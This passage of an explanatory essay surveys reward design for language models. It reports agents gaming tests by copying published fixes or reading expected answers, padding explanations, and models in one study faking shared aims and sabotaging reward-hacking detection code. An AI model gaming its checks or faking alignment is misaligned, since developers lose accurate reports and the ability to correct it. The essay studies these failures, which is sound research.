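People also expect an honest speaker to give the real reasons for a decision. Usually nobody can list these exactly, but Arunkumar, Gandhudi and colleagues (2026), in *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked*, built a setting in which a program can. The decisions come from written access policies, which allow or block a request according to ten features, such as the user's role and the tool requested. Because these features have only 124,416 possible combinations, the program can find all the true reasons for a decision. Each is a set of features that settles the decision whatever the other features are, and that would no longer settle it if any feature were removed from the set.

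The exact reward is the harmonic mean of the share of cited features that matter and how fully the cited features cover a true reason. Arunkumar and colleagues trained a 4-billion-parameter model to explain decisions, using either this reward or an inexact substitute. They scored the results with the exact reward on policies the model had not seen. Training on the exact reward raised the score from 0.73 to an average of 0.87 over two runs.

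One substitute for the exact reward scored the model on whether it cited enough features to settle the decision. By the end of training, the model scored 0.94 on this substitute, but its true faithfulness had fallen to 0.67. The substitute did not penalize extra features, so the model padded its explanations. In one case it cited eight features when three settled the decision. If only those three mattered, the exact reward would give this explanation about 0.55. Another substitute rewarded only the right decision. The model reached the maximum almost at once and then learned nothing from 137 of the 150 training steps.

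A language-model judge did no measurable harm, with a final score of 0.865. That result comes from a single run, in which the judge only identified which features an explanation cited. The true reasons still came from the program. After this training, the researchers audited the judge and found that it usually ranked explanations in the right order. These results support using judges for well-defined parts of a check, but not for deciding on their own what the real reasons are.

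In ten further runs with other software, models and settings, the padding reward always gave a worse result than the exact reward, and in seven the difference exceeded two standard errors. But the losses were smaller, ranging from 0.02 to 0.10 compared with 0.22 in the original experiment, and none of the explanations that Arunkumar and colleagues tested accounts for the gap.

Even the exact measure can give a high score to a poor explanation. On a set of real public policies, the model that had learned to pad its explanations got the highest overall score, because an explanation that cites nearly every feature rarely misses a true reason. But it mixed more irrelevant features in with the relevant ones than the model trained on the exact reward did, and most readers would probably find its explanations worse.

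The program has a list of the policy's reasons but not the model's. A model could name the right features after reaching its answer some other way, so the exact reward here tests whether an explanation is true of the policy, but not whether it reflects how the model reached its answer. When a model explains its own decision, no comparable list exists. Developers can test such explanations indirectly by changing a detail the model cited as important and checking whether its answer changes. Arunkumar and colleagues mention related work that rewards explanations for helping another system predict the model's answers to altered questions. That can expose a false explanation, but only for the alterations someone tries.

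### What the reader comes away believing

A true and sincere answer can still mislead. Cundy and Gleave count an answer as deceptive only if it contradicts the facts supplied, so an answer that omits the crucial fact would pass. "The museum opens at ten on Mondays" would also pass if checked against an answer key on opening hours.

The most direct test is to ask readers whether the museum will be open next Monday, before and after they read the answer. If the share who say yes rises from 50% to 90% but the museum will be closed, the answer has misled them, although every sentence in it is true. This is a much better test than asking readers whether the answer seemed honest, because people can trust a misleading answer, just as Wen and colleagues' evaluators approved wrong ones.

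Someone still has to choose the questions, because an answer can leave a reader with countless false beliefs and a quiz covers only a few of them. A model trained hard against a fixed quiz would learn to make readers pass it. It might also add every caveat it could, so that readers missed the one that mattered. The same words can mislead one reader but not another who already knows about the holiday. Even perfect knowledge of the reader's mind would not settle how much a speaker has to volunteer.

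### How far each notion can be pushed

Where a reliable answer key exists, developers can optimize heavily for true answers, as long as they also reward admissions of ignorance. For long answers on disputed or obscure subjects, a judge has to replace the key, and that judge has the same limits as other learned scorers.

*Calibrated confidence* is the part of honesty that comes closest to theorem proving. If a model is graded by the Brier score, with a point added for each right answer, it gains nothing by misstating its confidence or choosing a worse answer, as long as its answers are marked correctly. Developers can also grade forecasts this way once the outcome is known, but they can't grade answers to questions that nobody will ever settle. They also have to measure each time how well calibration carries over from one kind of question to another.

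Developers can check a model's sincerity in staged cases, where they gave the model the facts and know what it should report. Passing these tests is evidence of sincerity, but a model that reports what people would believe could also pass. Confessions and lie detectors improve the odds of honest reports under moderate optimization pressure, but neither justifies searching without limit for answers that pass, as a proof kernel does.

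*Avoiding false impressions.* Reader tests can reveal particular misunderstandings, but nobody can list them all. The tests are probably more useful for examining a finished model than as a training reward, because a model trained to pass them could learn to do so while misleading readers about something else.

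## Systems scored both ways, and what they suggest about trained agents

Developers usually score a chatbot in a *mixed regime*, with exact checkers for some of what they want and learned scorers for the rest. The results depend on how they combine the scores. They also depend on what kind of agent the training has produced, because no scorer is running during most of a chatbot's use.

### Adding the scores or using one as a gate

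Suppose a user asks for a program and an explanation of how it works. Tests give the program a score e, which is 1 for a pass and 0 for a failure, and a learned scorer gives the whole answer a score l between 0 and 1. A weighted sum combines them as

r = w × e + (1 − w) × l,

where w is the weight of the exact check. A gate multiplies them instead, so r = e × l, and an answer that fails the tests earns nothing however good the rest of it looks.

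In the table, answer A has a working program and a plain, accurate explanation. Answer B also has a working program, but its polished explanation would mislead the user about what the program does. Answer C has the most impressive explanation, but its program doesn't work.

| Answer | Exact check | Learned score | True quality | Sum with equal weights | Gate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.80 | 0.60 |
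| B | 1 | 0.9 | 0.3 | 0.95 | 0.90 |
| C | 0 | 1.0 | 0 | 0.50 | 0 |

The learned score alone picks C, which is worthless. The sum and the gate both pick B, so the exact check stops C from winning but doesn't correct the learned scorer's mistaken preference for B over A. A and B both pass the tests, so only the learned scorer can separate them. Changing the weight w doesn't help, because B's total exceeds A's by 0.3 × (1 − w) for any w below 1, and at w = 1 they tie.

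With a sum, C beats B if w is below 1/11, because failing the tests then lowers the total very little. If the learned score has no upper limit, a large enough overestimate can outweigh the exact check at any weight below 1. A gate rules this out but makes training harder. If every answer in a GRPO group fails, a gate gives them all zero and the model learns nothing from that group. A sum can still rank the answers, but only by their learned scores, so training makes the failures that the learned scorer rates highest more likely.

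Once the model is good enough at the tests that every answer in a group passes, the sum and the gate both rank the group by the learned score alone. The standard GRPO formula then divides by the standard deviation of the rewards, which cancels the learned score's weight. Suppose half the answers have a learned score of 0.88 and half have 0.92. Their advantages are −1 and +1 whether the weight is 0.5 or 0.01. So even if a developer gives the learned scorer a small weight as a precaution, it may still control training on every request whose exact part the model has mastered.

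Developers can also use the learned score only as a threshold. If the system picks at random among answers that pass the tests and have a learned score of at least 0.5, it returns A or B, with an average quality of 0.45. Picking the higher-scoring of the two returns B, with a quality of 0.3. The threshold helps here only because the learned scorer ranks A and B the wrong way round. If their true qualities were swapped, picking the higher-scoring answer would give 0.6, while picking at random would still give 0.45. A threshold suits a scorer that gives bad answers low scores but ranks the better ones unreliably.

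A learned scorer can safely go first when an exact test covers everything the user wants, though few requests to a chatbot allow such a test. Ju, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Automated Conjecture Resolution with Formal Verification*, used this order to settle a question in algebra that D. D. Anderson had posed in 2014. One language-model agent writes a proof in ordinary mathematical language, and a reviewing agent looks for gaps and sends the proof back for revision. Once the reviewer accepts it, a separate system translates the proof into Lean and fills in missing steps. If the reviewer accepts a bad proof, the translation effort is wasted, but Lean's kernel still rejects the proof. People only have to confirm that the formal statement and its definitions match the original question.

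### Reward designs in recent models

The Chinese company DeepSeek kept the two kinds of scorer mostly apart when it trained its reasoning model R1. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) first describes a forerunner, R1-Zero, whose rewards came only from rules. One rule checked the final answer or ran the program on test cases, another checked the format, and the two had equal weight. R1-Zero's accuracy on a 2024 mathematics competition rose from 15.6% to 77.9% during training. The team used no learned reward model for reasoning tasks because it had seen models exploit such scorers in large-scale training. Retraining the scorer to prevent this would also have taken a lot of computation.

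R1-Zero's reasoning was hard to read and sometimes mixed languages. For R1, the team added a reward equal to the share of words in the intended language. This slightly lowered performance on the tasks, but the team accepted the loss because people prefer readable reasoning. So developers may have to trade one goal against another even when a program can score both.

Two reward models scored answers to general requests. One estimated helpfulness and learned from 66,000 pairs of answers, and the other estimated safety and learned from 106,000 prompts with answers labelled safe or unsafe. An earlier DeepSeek model, rather than people, chose the better answer in each helpfulness pair. The team also kept the preferred and rejected answers similar in length overall, so that the helpfulness model wouldn't learn to favor long ones.

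*DeepSeek-R1* writes the total reward as the sum of a reasoning term, a general term and a language term, but the type of request determines which scorer applies. Rules score mathematics and code, and a reward model scores general requests. A pleasant tone therefore can't make up for a wrong answer to a mathematics problem. Answers to general requests, though, get no exact check except on their format.

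The team also limited how long the reward models could influence training. The final stage of reinforcement learning lasted 1,700 steps, and the team used preference-based rewards only in the last 400. They had found that more steps with these rewards could lead to *reward hacking*, in which a model earns reward in ways its designers did not intend. In effect, they stopped early on a curve like the one Gao and colleagues measured, and chose the stopping point based on what they saw in training.

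Scores before and after the final stage changed as follows:

| Benchmark | How it scores answers | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlpacaEval 2.0 | Language-model judge | 62.1 | 87.6 |
| ArenaHard | Language-model judge | 75.6 | 92.3 |
| IF-Eval | Program that checks instructions | 78.1 | 83.3 |
| AIME 2024 (mathematics) | Answer key | 78.1 | 79.8 |
| LiveCodeBench (programming) | Test cases | 64.6 | 65.9 |

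The largest gains are on the two benchmarks with language-model judges. Some of this improvement is probably real, since the model also got better at following checkable instructions. But ArenaHard is not an independent test, because the team used the benchmark's prompt format to collect the comparisons that trained the helpfulness model. The stage also included reasoning tasks, so the table doesn't isolate the effect of the 400 steps. The results still suggest that a short period of preference training doesn't have to damage performance in mathematics or programming.

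The DeepSeek team concluded that a dependable reward is hard to build for tasks such as writing. For these tasks, they relied on human-annotated examples and ran reinforcement learning for only a few hundred steps.

Moonshot AI, another Chinese company, tried to use exact checks to improve the learned scorer itself. The *Kimi K2 Technical Report* (2025) describes a large collection of checkable tasks, including logic puzzles, mathematics and programs with unit tests. For creative writing and open-ended questions, the model acts as a critic and compares pairs of its own answers against rubrics. Some rubrics express the general values Moonshot wants, some are meant to prevent reward hacking, and Moonshot's staff write others for particular kinds of instruction. During training, the developers keep updating the critic on the model's latest answers to checkable tasks. They expect the critic's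 improved judgement to carry over to tasks without exact tests.

This should help the critic keep up as the model's answers change. But the checkable tasks can correct only the kinds of error they contain. Practice at spotting wrong arithmetic may help the critic catch a false figure in a business letter, but it doesn't train the critic to recognize a letter that is accurate but tactless. The critic is also the same model as the writer, so both may miss the same errors. The report credits the design with gains in creative writing and in understanding what users want, although improvement over a whole training process doesn't show how much updating the critic contributed.

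Moonshot added other safeguards against exploitation. One is a check for answers that falsely claim to have followed an instruction. Another cuts off and penalizes answers that exceed a length limit for their type of task, which should discourage padding that rubrics can reward.

*DeepSeek-V4* (2026) describes a more complete separation. DeepSeek trained a different expert model for each field, such as mathematics, coding, agent tasks and instruction following, with rewards designed for that field. It then trained a single model to match the experts. This model writes an answer, and training moves its word-by-word probabilities closer to those of the experts. Because the experts are trained separately, a flaw in one field's reward can't distort the training of another field's expert. But if an expert has learned to exploit its reward, the final model may learn the same habit by imitation.

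### Coding agents that pass for the wrong reason

A coding agent with access to a real computer can pass the tests used to check its work in ways its developers did not want. *MiMo-V2.6* (2026), on a model from the Chinese company Xiaomi, describes agents that were supposed to repair faulty software from a bug report. Some found the fix that the software's maintainers had already published and based their repair on it. These repairs passed the tests, so the reward strengthened looking up answers rather than diagnosing faults.

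Xiaomi responded partly by changing the environments and auditing them throughout training. It also changed what the model learned before reinforcement learning. The developers took cases of this behavior and had the model reconsider and rewrite the faulty reasoning step, then continue with actions that fitted the task. They added the corrected examples to the training data and report that this improved the model's behavior.

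An audit in *K2-Horizon* (2026) gives an idea of how common reward hacking is in a finished model. The model made 712 attempts at 89 command-line tasks, and 500 passed the tests. A language-model judge read the full record of every passing attempt and classed 24 as reward hacking. Counting these as failures lowers the pass rate from 70.2% to 66.9%. In eight of the 24, the agent had read the expected answer in one of the task's files. In five, all on the same task, it had copied a fix from a public repository. One agent deleted a file it needed for its task, noticed it was gone, and later found the solution online.

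By the judge's count, over 95% of the passes were fair. But the judge is a learned scorer applied after an exact check, and it could have counted too many passes as fair or too few. Whether a pass is fair also depends on what the task is for. A user who only wants a bug fixed might be happy with the published fix, but a developer who wants to measure or train the ability to repair software learns nothing from it.

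### A maximizer, a score seeker or a bundle of dispositions

People disagree about what kind of agent would behave as the agents in these cases did. Discussions of alignment commonly use three *agent models*, or theoretical descriptions of a system as an agent.

A utility maximizer has a fixed measure U of how good each outcome is. It compares possible plans and chooses the plan p with the highest value of

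E[U(outcome of p)],

where E stands for the average over everything that might happen. With more time to plan, it does better by its own measure. If U leaves out something that people care about, more planning can make the omission worse. The maximizer pursues U whether or not anyone is scoring it.

A score seeker aims for high marks from whatever scorer it expects to face, so its behavior depends on its beliefs about that scorer. It has a reason to study how the scorer works and to change its approach when the scorer changes. If it were sure that nobody would ever grade a piece of work, it would have no reason to do the work well.

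A disposition is a tendency to act a certain way in a certain kind of situation, and a bundle of dispositions has no single goal. Training strengthens the dispositions that led to reward. They carry over to new situations that resemble the old ones, including situations where they bring no reward.

Suppose training has rewarded a coding agent for storing the expected answers whenever it can read the tests. A user then asks it for a program, supplies no tests and will not grade the result. If the agent maximizes passed tests, it might write some easy tests and pass them. If it seeks a high score and knows there will be no grade, it would have no reason to cheat or to make an effort. If it is a bundle of dispositions, it would probably write an ordinary program, unless something about the request resembled the training tasks closely enough to trigger the habit of storing answers.

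In his 2022 essay *Reward Is Not the Optimization Target*, the alignment researcher Alex Turner argued against assuming that trained systems have reward as their goal. During training, reward determines how to adjust the system's weights. The system only needs to have computed something that led to rewarded behavior. It does not need to represent the reward, let alone pursue it.

This is a good reason not to treat score seeking as inevitable, but it doesn't make score seeking unlikely. Language models learn from text that includes a lot about how developers train and test AI. If working out what earns a high score raises the reward on many tasks, training will strengthen that disposition too, and the bundle will contain something very like a score seeker. The three models can therefore overlap, and only cases where they predict different behavior can help us choose between them.

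Beren Millidge's *Deconfusing Direct vs Amortised Optimization* (2022) draws a related distinction between two ways a system can find answers. Direct optimization searches for a solution to the problem at hand, so it can usually do better with more computation. Amortized optimization learns from many solved problems to go straight to an answer, much as an experienced driver brakes without comparing alternatives. The quality of its answers depends on what it learned and how well that carries over to new problems. The utility maximizer is a model of direct optimization, while learned dispositions are closer to amortized optimization.

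### AlphaProof's search and its networks

AlphaProof contains both kinds of optimization in separate parts, as Hubert, Mehta and colleagues (2025) explain in *Olympiad-level formal mathematical reasoning with reinforcement learning*. A neural network with 3 billion parameters takes the current proof state as input. It outputs a set of tactics to try, with a probability for each (the policy), and an estimate of how many more tactics the proof will need (the value). Each tactic subtracts one point, so a value of −5 means that about five tactics remain.

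The search repeatedly chooses the tactic with the highest value of

Q + c × π × √N / (n + 1).

Here π is the policy's probability for the tactic, n is how many times the search has tried it, N is the number of tries for all tactics at that point, and c sets how much the search explores. The full version also adjusts how strongly the policy's preferences count. Q equals γ^(d − 1), where d is the estimated number of steps left and γ is a number below 1, so Q is larger when the end of the proof looks close.

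A made-up example shows how the search can choose a tactic that the policy rated less likely. Let γ be 0.9 and c be 1. The policy gives tactic X a probability of 0.6 and tactic Y a probability of 0.1, and the search has tried X ten times and Y six times. The search estimates that X leads to a state with about nine steps left and Y to a state with about three. X then scores 0.43 + 0.22 = 0.65, and Y scores 0.81 + 0.06 = 0.87. The search tries Y next, despite the policy's much higher probability for X, because Y seems to lead to a state with fewer steps left.

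The utility-maximizer model describes this outer search fairly well, since the search compares options by where they lead, using a fixed measure. Even here the fit is loose, because the search stops at the first complete proof, though a shorter one might exist. During training, a separate program also randomly assigns AlphaProof to prove or disprove each statement, so the goal comes from outside and changes from task to task.

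The policy, by contrast, is trained to predict the tactics in proofs and disproofs that the search has already found. About one-tenth of its training data is human-written, and failed attempts are discarded. The reward of −1 per tactic is not part of the policy's training objective and affects the policy only by influencing which proofs the search finds. If another reward had led the search to the same proofs, the policy would have learned the same things. The policy is best described as a large set of dispositions to suggest certain tactics in certain kinds of proof state.

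The value output predicts the score, which makes it the nearest thing in AlphaProof to an internal representation of reward. But predicting a score is different from pursuing it, and the value output only supplies a number that the search program acts on.

As training went on, the network learned much of what the search had found. The final version solved about 30% of a set of past Olympiad problems with only 300 rounds of search per problem, while earlier versions solved fewer even with vastly more search. More search still helped the final version, raising its solve rate on the same set from 33.2% with two minutes on one of Google's processors to 43.7% with 12 hours. Hubert and colleagues raised the rate to 58.3% by training the network further on huge numbers of variants of the problems they wanted to solve.

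AlphaProof therefore shows that a system can be very good at maximizing a score without its learned part having to be a maximizer. It cannot show whether the policy would pursue the score if it had the chance, because the policy can only propose tactics and cannot investigate its scorer or act outside the proof. The clean division between the learned part and the search is also specific to this design. A chatbot has no separate search program, and any searching it does happens inside the network or in its written reasoning, where it is much harder to distinguish from habit.

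### Go programs that lose to weak opponents

Go programs also combine search with learned networks, and they learn from exactly scored games. Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2023), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, tested how robust such programs are by training an adversary solely to beat KataGo, one of the strongest. The adversary won more than 97% of its games against KataGo playing at superhuman strength, even though human amateurs could beat the adversary. In its most effective attack, it drew KataGo into building a large ring of stones, which KataGo treated as safe until it was too late. Human experts learned the attack and used it without a computer's help.

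A system that perfectly maximized wins would not lose to this attack. More search per move made the attack less successful but did not stop it, probably because the search relies on the learned networks to choose which lines of play to explore. The networks seem to evaluate positions by their resemblance to positions from training, and games between strong programs rarely contain large rings. This is consistent with the system having learned dispositions that work extremely well in familiar situations.

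In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (2024), Tseng, McLean and colleagues later tested three defences against this weakness. One trained the program on hand-made positions that featured the attack, another trained it against a series of new adversaries, and the third used a different kind of network. Some defences stopped known attacks, but freshly trained adversaries beat all three, mostly with new versions of the ring trick. Nobody can write a rule that picks out the dangerous positions for a network, as the LongCat developers could for dangerous edits to a proof file.

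The Go results are also relevant to Moonshot's plan to refine a critic with exact verdicts. A Go program's value network is a learned scorer trained on millions of exactly scored games, yet an adversary that searches for its errors still finds them. Exact verdicts can make a learned scorer much more accurate, but it can still make mistakes.

We can't tell from these games what the program's aim is, if it has one. A maximizer with limited foresight, a score seeker and a bundle of dispositions could all be trying to win and still fail in the same way. KataGo's losses are evidence about the limits of its skill, but they don't show that it learned to pursue something other than winning.

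### Agents that know about the shortcut

Language-model agents offer better evidence about aims, because they often write down what they are doing. The experiments in *BAITBENCH* (2026) gave agents machine-learning tasks that contained optional shortcuts. Two judges agreed that 681 runs were reward hacking, and a language model then classified what the agents had written in those runs:

| What the agent wrote | Runs | Share |
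|---|---|---|
| Identified the shortcut and presented it as a successful strategy | 291 | 43% |
| Questioned whether the method was valid | 113 | 17% |
| Discussed only whether the result would generalize | 225 | 33% |
| Showed no awareness, or left no usable text | 52 | 8% |

The most informative runs are the 113 in which the agent questioned the method and still submitted the result. An agent that cared mainly about a high score would behave this way, and ignorance can't explain it. METR, an organization that evaluates AI systems, reported in August 2026 that agents in one incident seemed mainly to be trying to understand how their scorer worked.

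Both observations fit the score-seeker model, but a simpler habit could produce some of the same behavior. An agent that has learned to keep trying until a number improves, and then to report success, would also take shortcuts and describe them as achievements. The two explanations predict different behavior when the agent has reason to think that the shortcut won't count. *BAITBENCH* includes a version of the prompt that raises the issue of validity. For one model, Kimi K2.5, this made no difference on average, though the uncertainty allows for a change of up to 5.7 percentage points either way. A score seeker that took the prompt as a hint about grading should have cheated less. The result is weak evidence for habit in a single model, and a score seeker might have behaved the same way if it doubted that anyone would check.

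### Misbehavior that spread, and how reframing changed it

The most informative experiment on this question is Anthropic's *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* (2025). MacDiarmid, Wright and colleagues started with a pretrained language model and gave it information about ways to cheat on programming tests, such as ending the program early with a signal that the testing software counts as a pass. They then chose real programming tasks from Anthropic's own training on which these tricks worked, and trained the model on them by reinforcement learning.

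The model learned to cheat, as the researchers expected. It also started to misbehave in ways the training had never rewarded. In staged tests, it pretended to share its developers' aims, cooperated with malicious users and reasoned about harmful goals. When they asked it to work on code for detecting reward hacking, it tried to sabotage the work about 12% of the time.

They then gave the model ordinary preference training with chat-like requests, so it was scored both ways. Afterwards it behaved well in chats but still misbehaved when it worked as an agent. The learned scorer had corrected behavior in the situations it covered, but the effects of the faulty exact check remained elsewhere. More varied safety training worked better, as did preventing the cheating.

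In the most surprising remedy, the researchers left the tests unchanged and told the model during training that exploiting them was acceptable in this setting. The model kept cheating, but the other misbehavior mostly did not appear. Similarly, few people become less honest at work because they bluff at poker, since everyone at the table understands that bluffing is part of the game.

These results don't fit a pure score seeker well. Sabotaging a cheating detector might help it get higher marks later, but cooperating with a malicious user would not. A maximizer whose fixed goal is passing tests might pretend to share its developers' aims so they would leave it alone, but it is hard to see why permission to cheat would remove its reason for pretending. Learned dispositions explain the pattern more naturally. When a model cheats without permission, training strengthens whatever in it produces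 forbidden behavior, and in text written by people, cheating goes together with other bad conduct. If the model has permission, the same actions count as following instructions.

The explanation is plausible, but the model of dispositions can fit almost any pattern after the fact, because nobody can yet list a network's dispositions in advance or say which situations it will treat as similar. Before the experiment, few people would have confidently predicted that one change to the instructions would matter so much. This flexibility gives the model an unfair advantage over the utility-maximizer model, whose predictions are more precise and therefore easier to prove wrong.

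The experiment has other limits. The researchers gave the model knowledge of how to cheat and chose tasks that allowed it, so the results don't show how often ordinary training would have the same effect. The tests measure the model's behavior only in situations that researchers designed. The explanation by association depends on learning from human text, so there is no reason to expect KataGo to become malicious after finding a flaw in the rules of a game.

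A program that cheats on its tests is still a bad program after reframing, so the developers still need a better checker. But the models trained with and without permission to cheat faced the same tests and learned the same tricks, yet behaved very differently elsewhere, so a description of the scorer would not have been enough to predict which of them would sabotage its developers' code.
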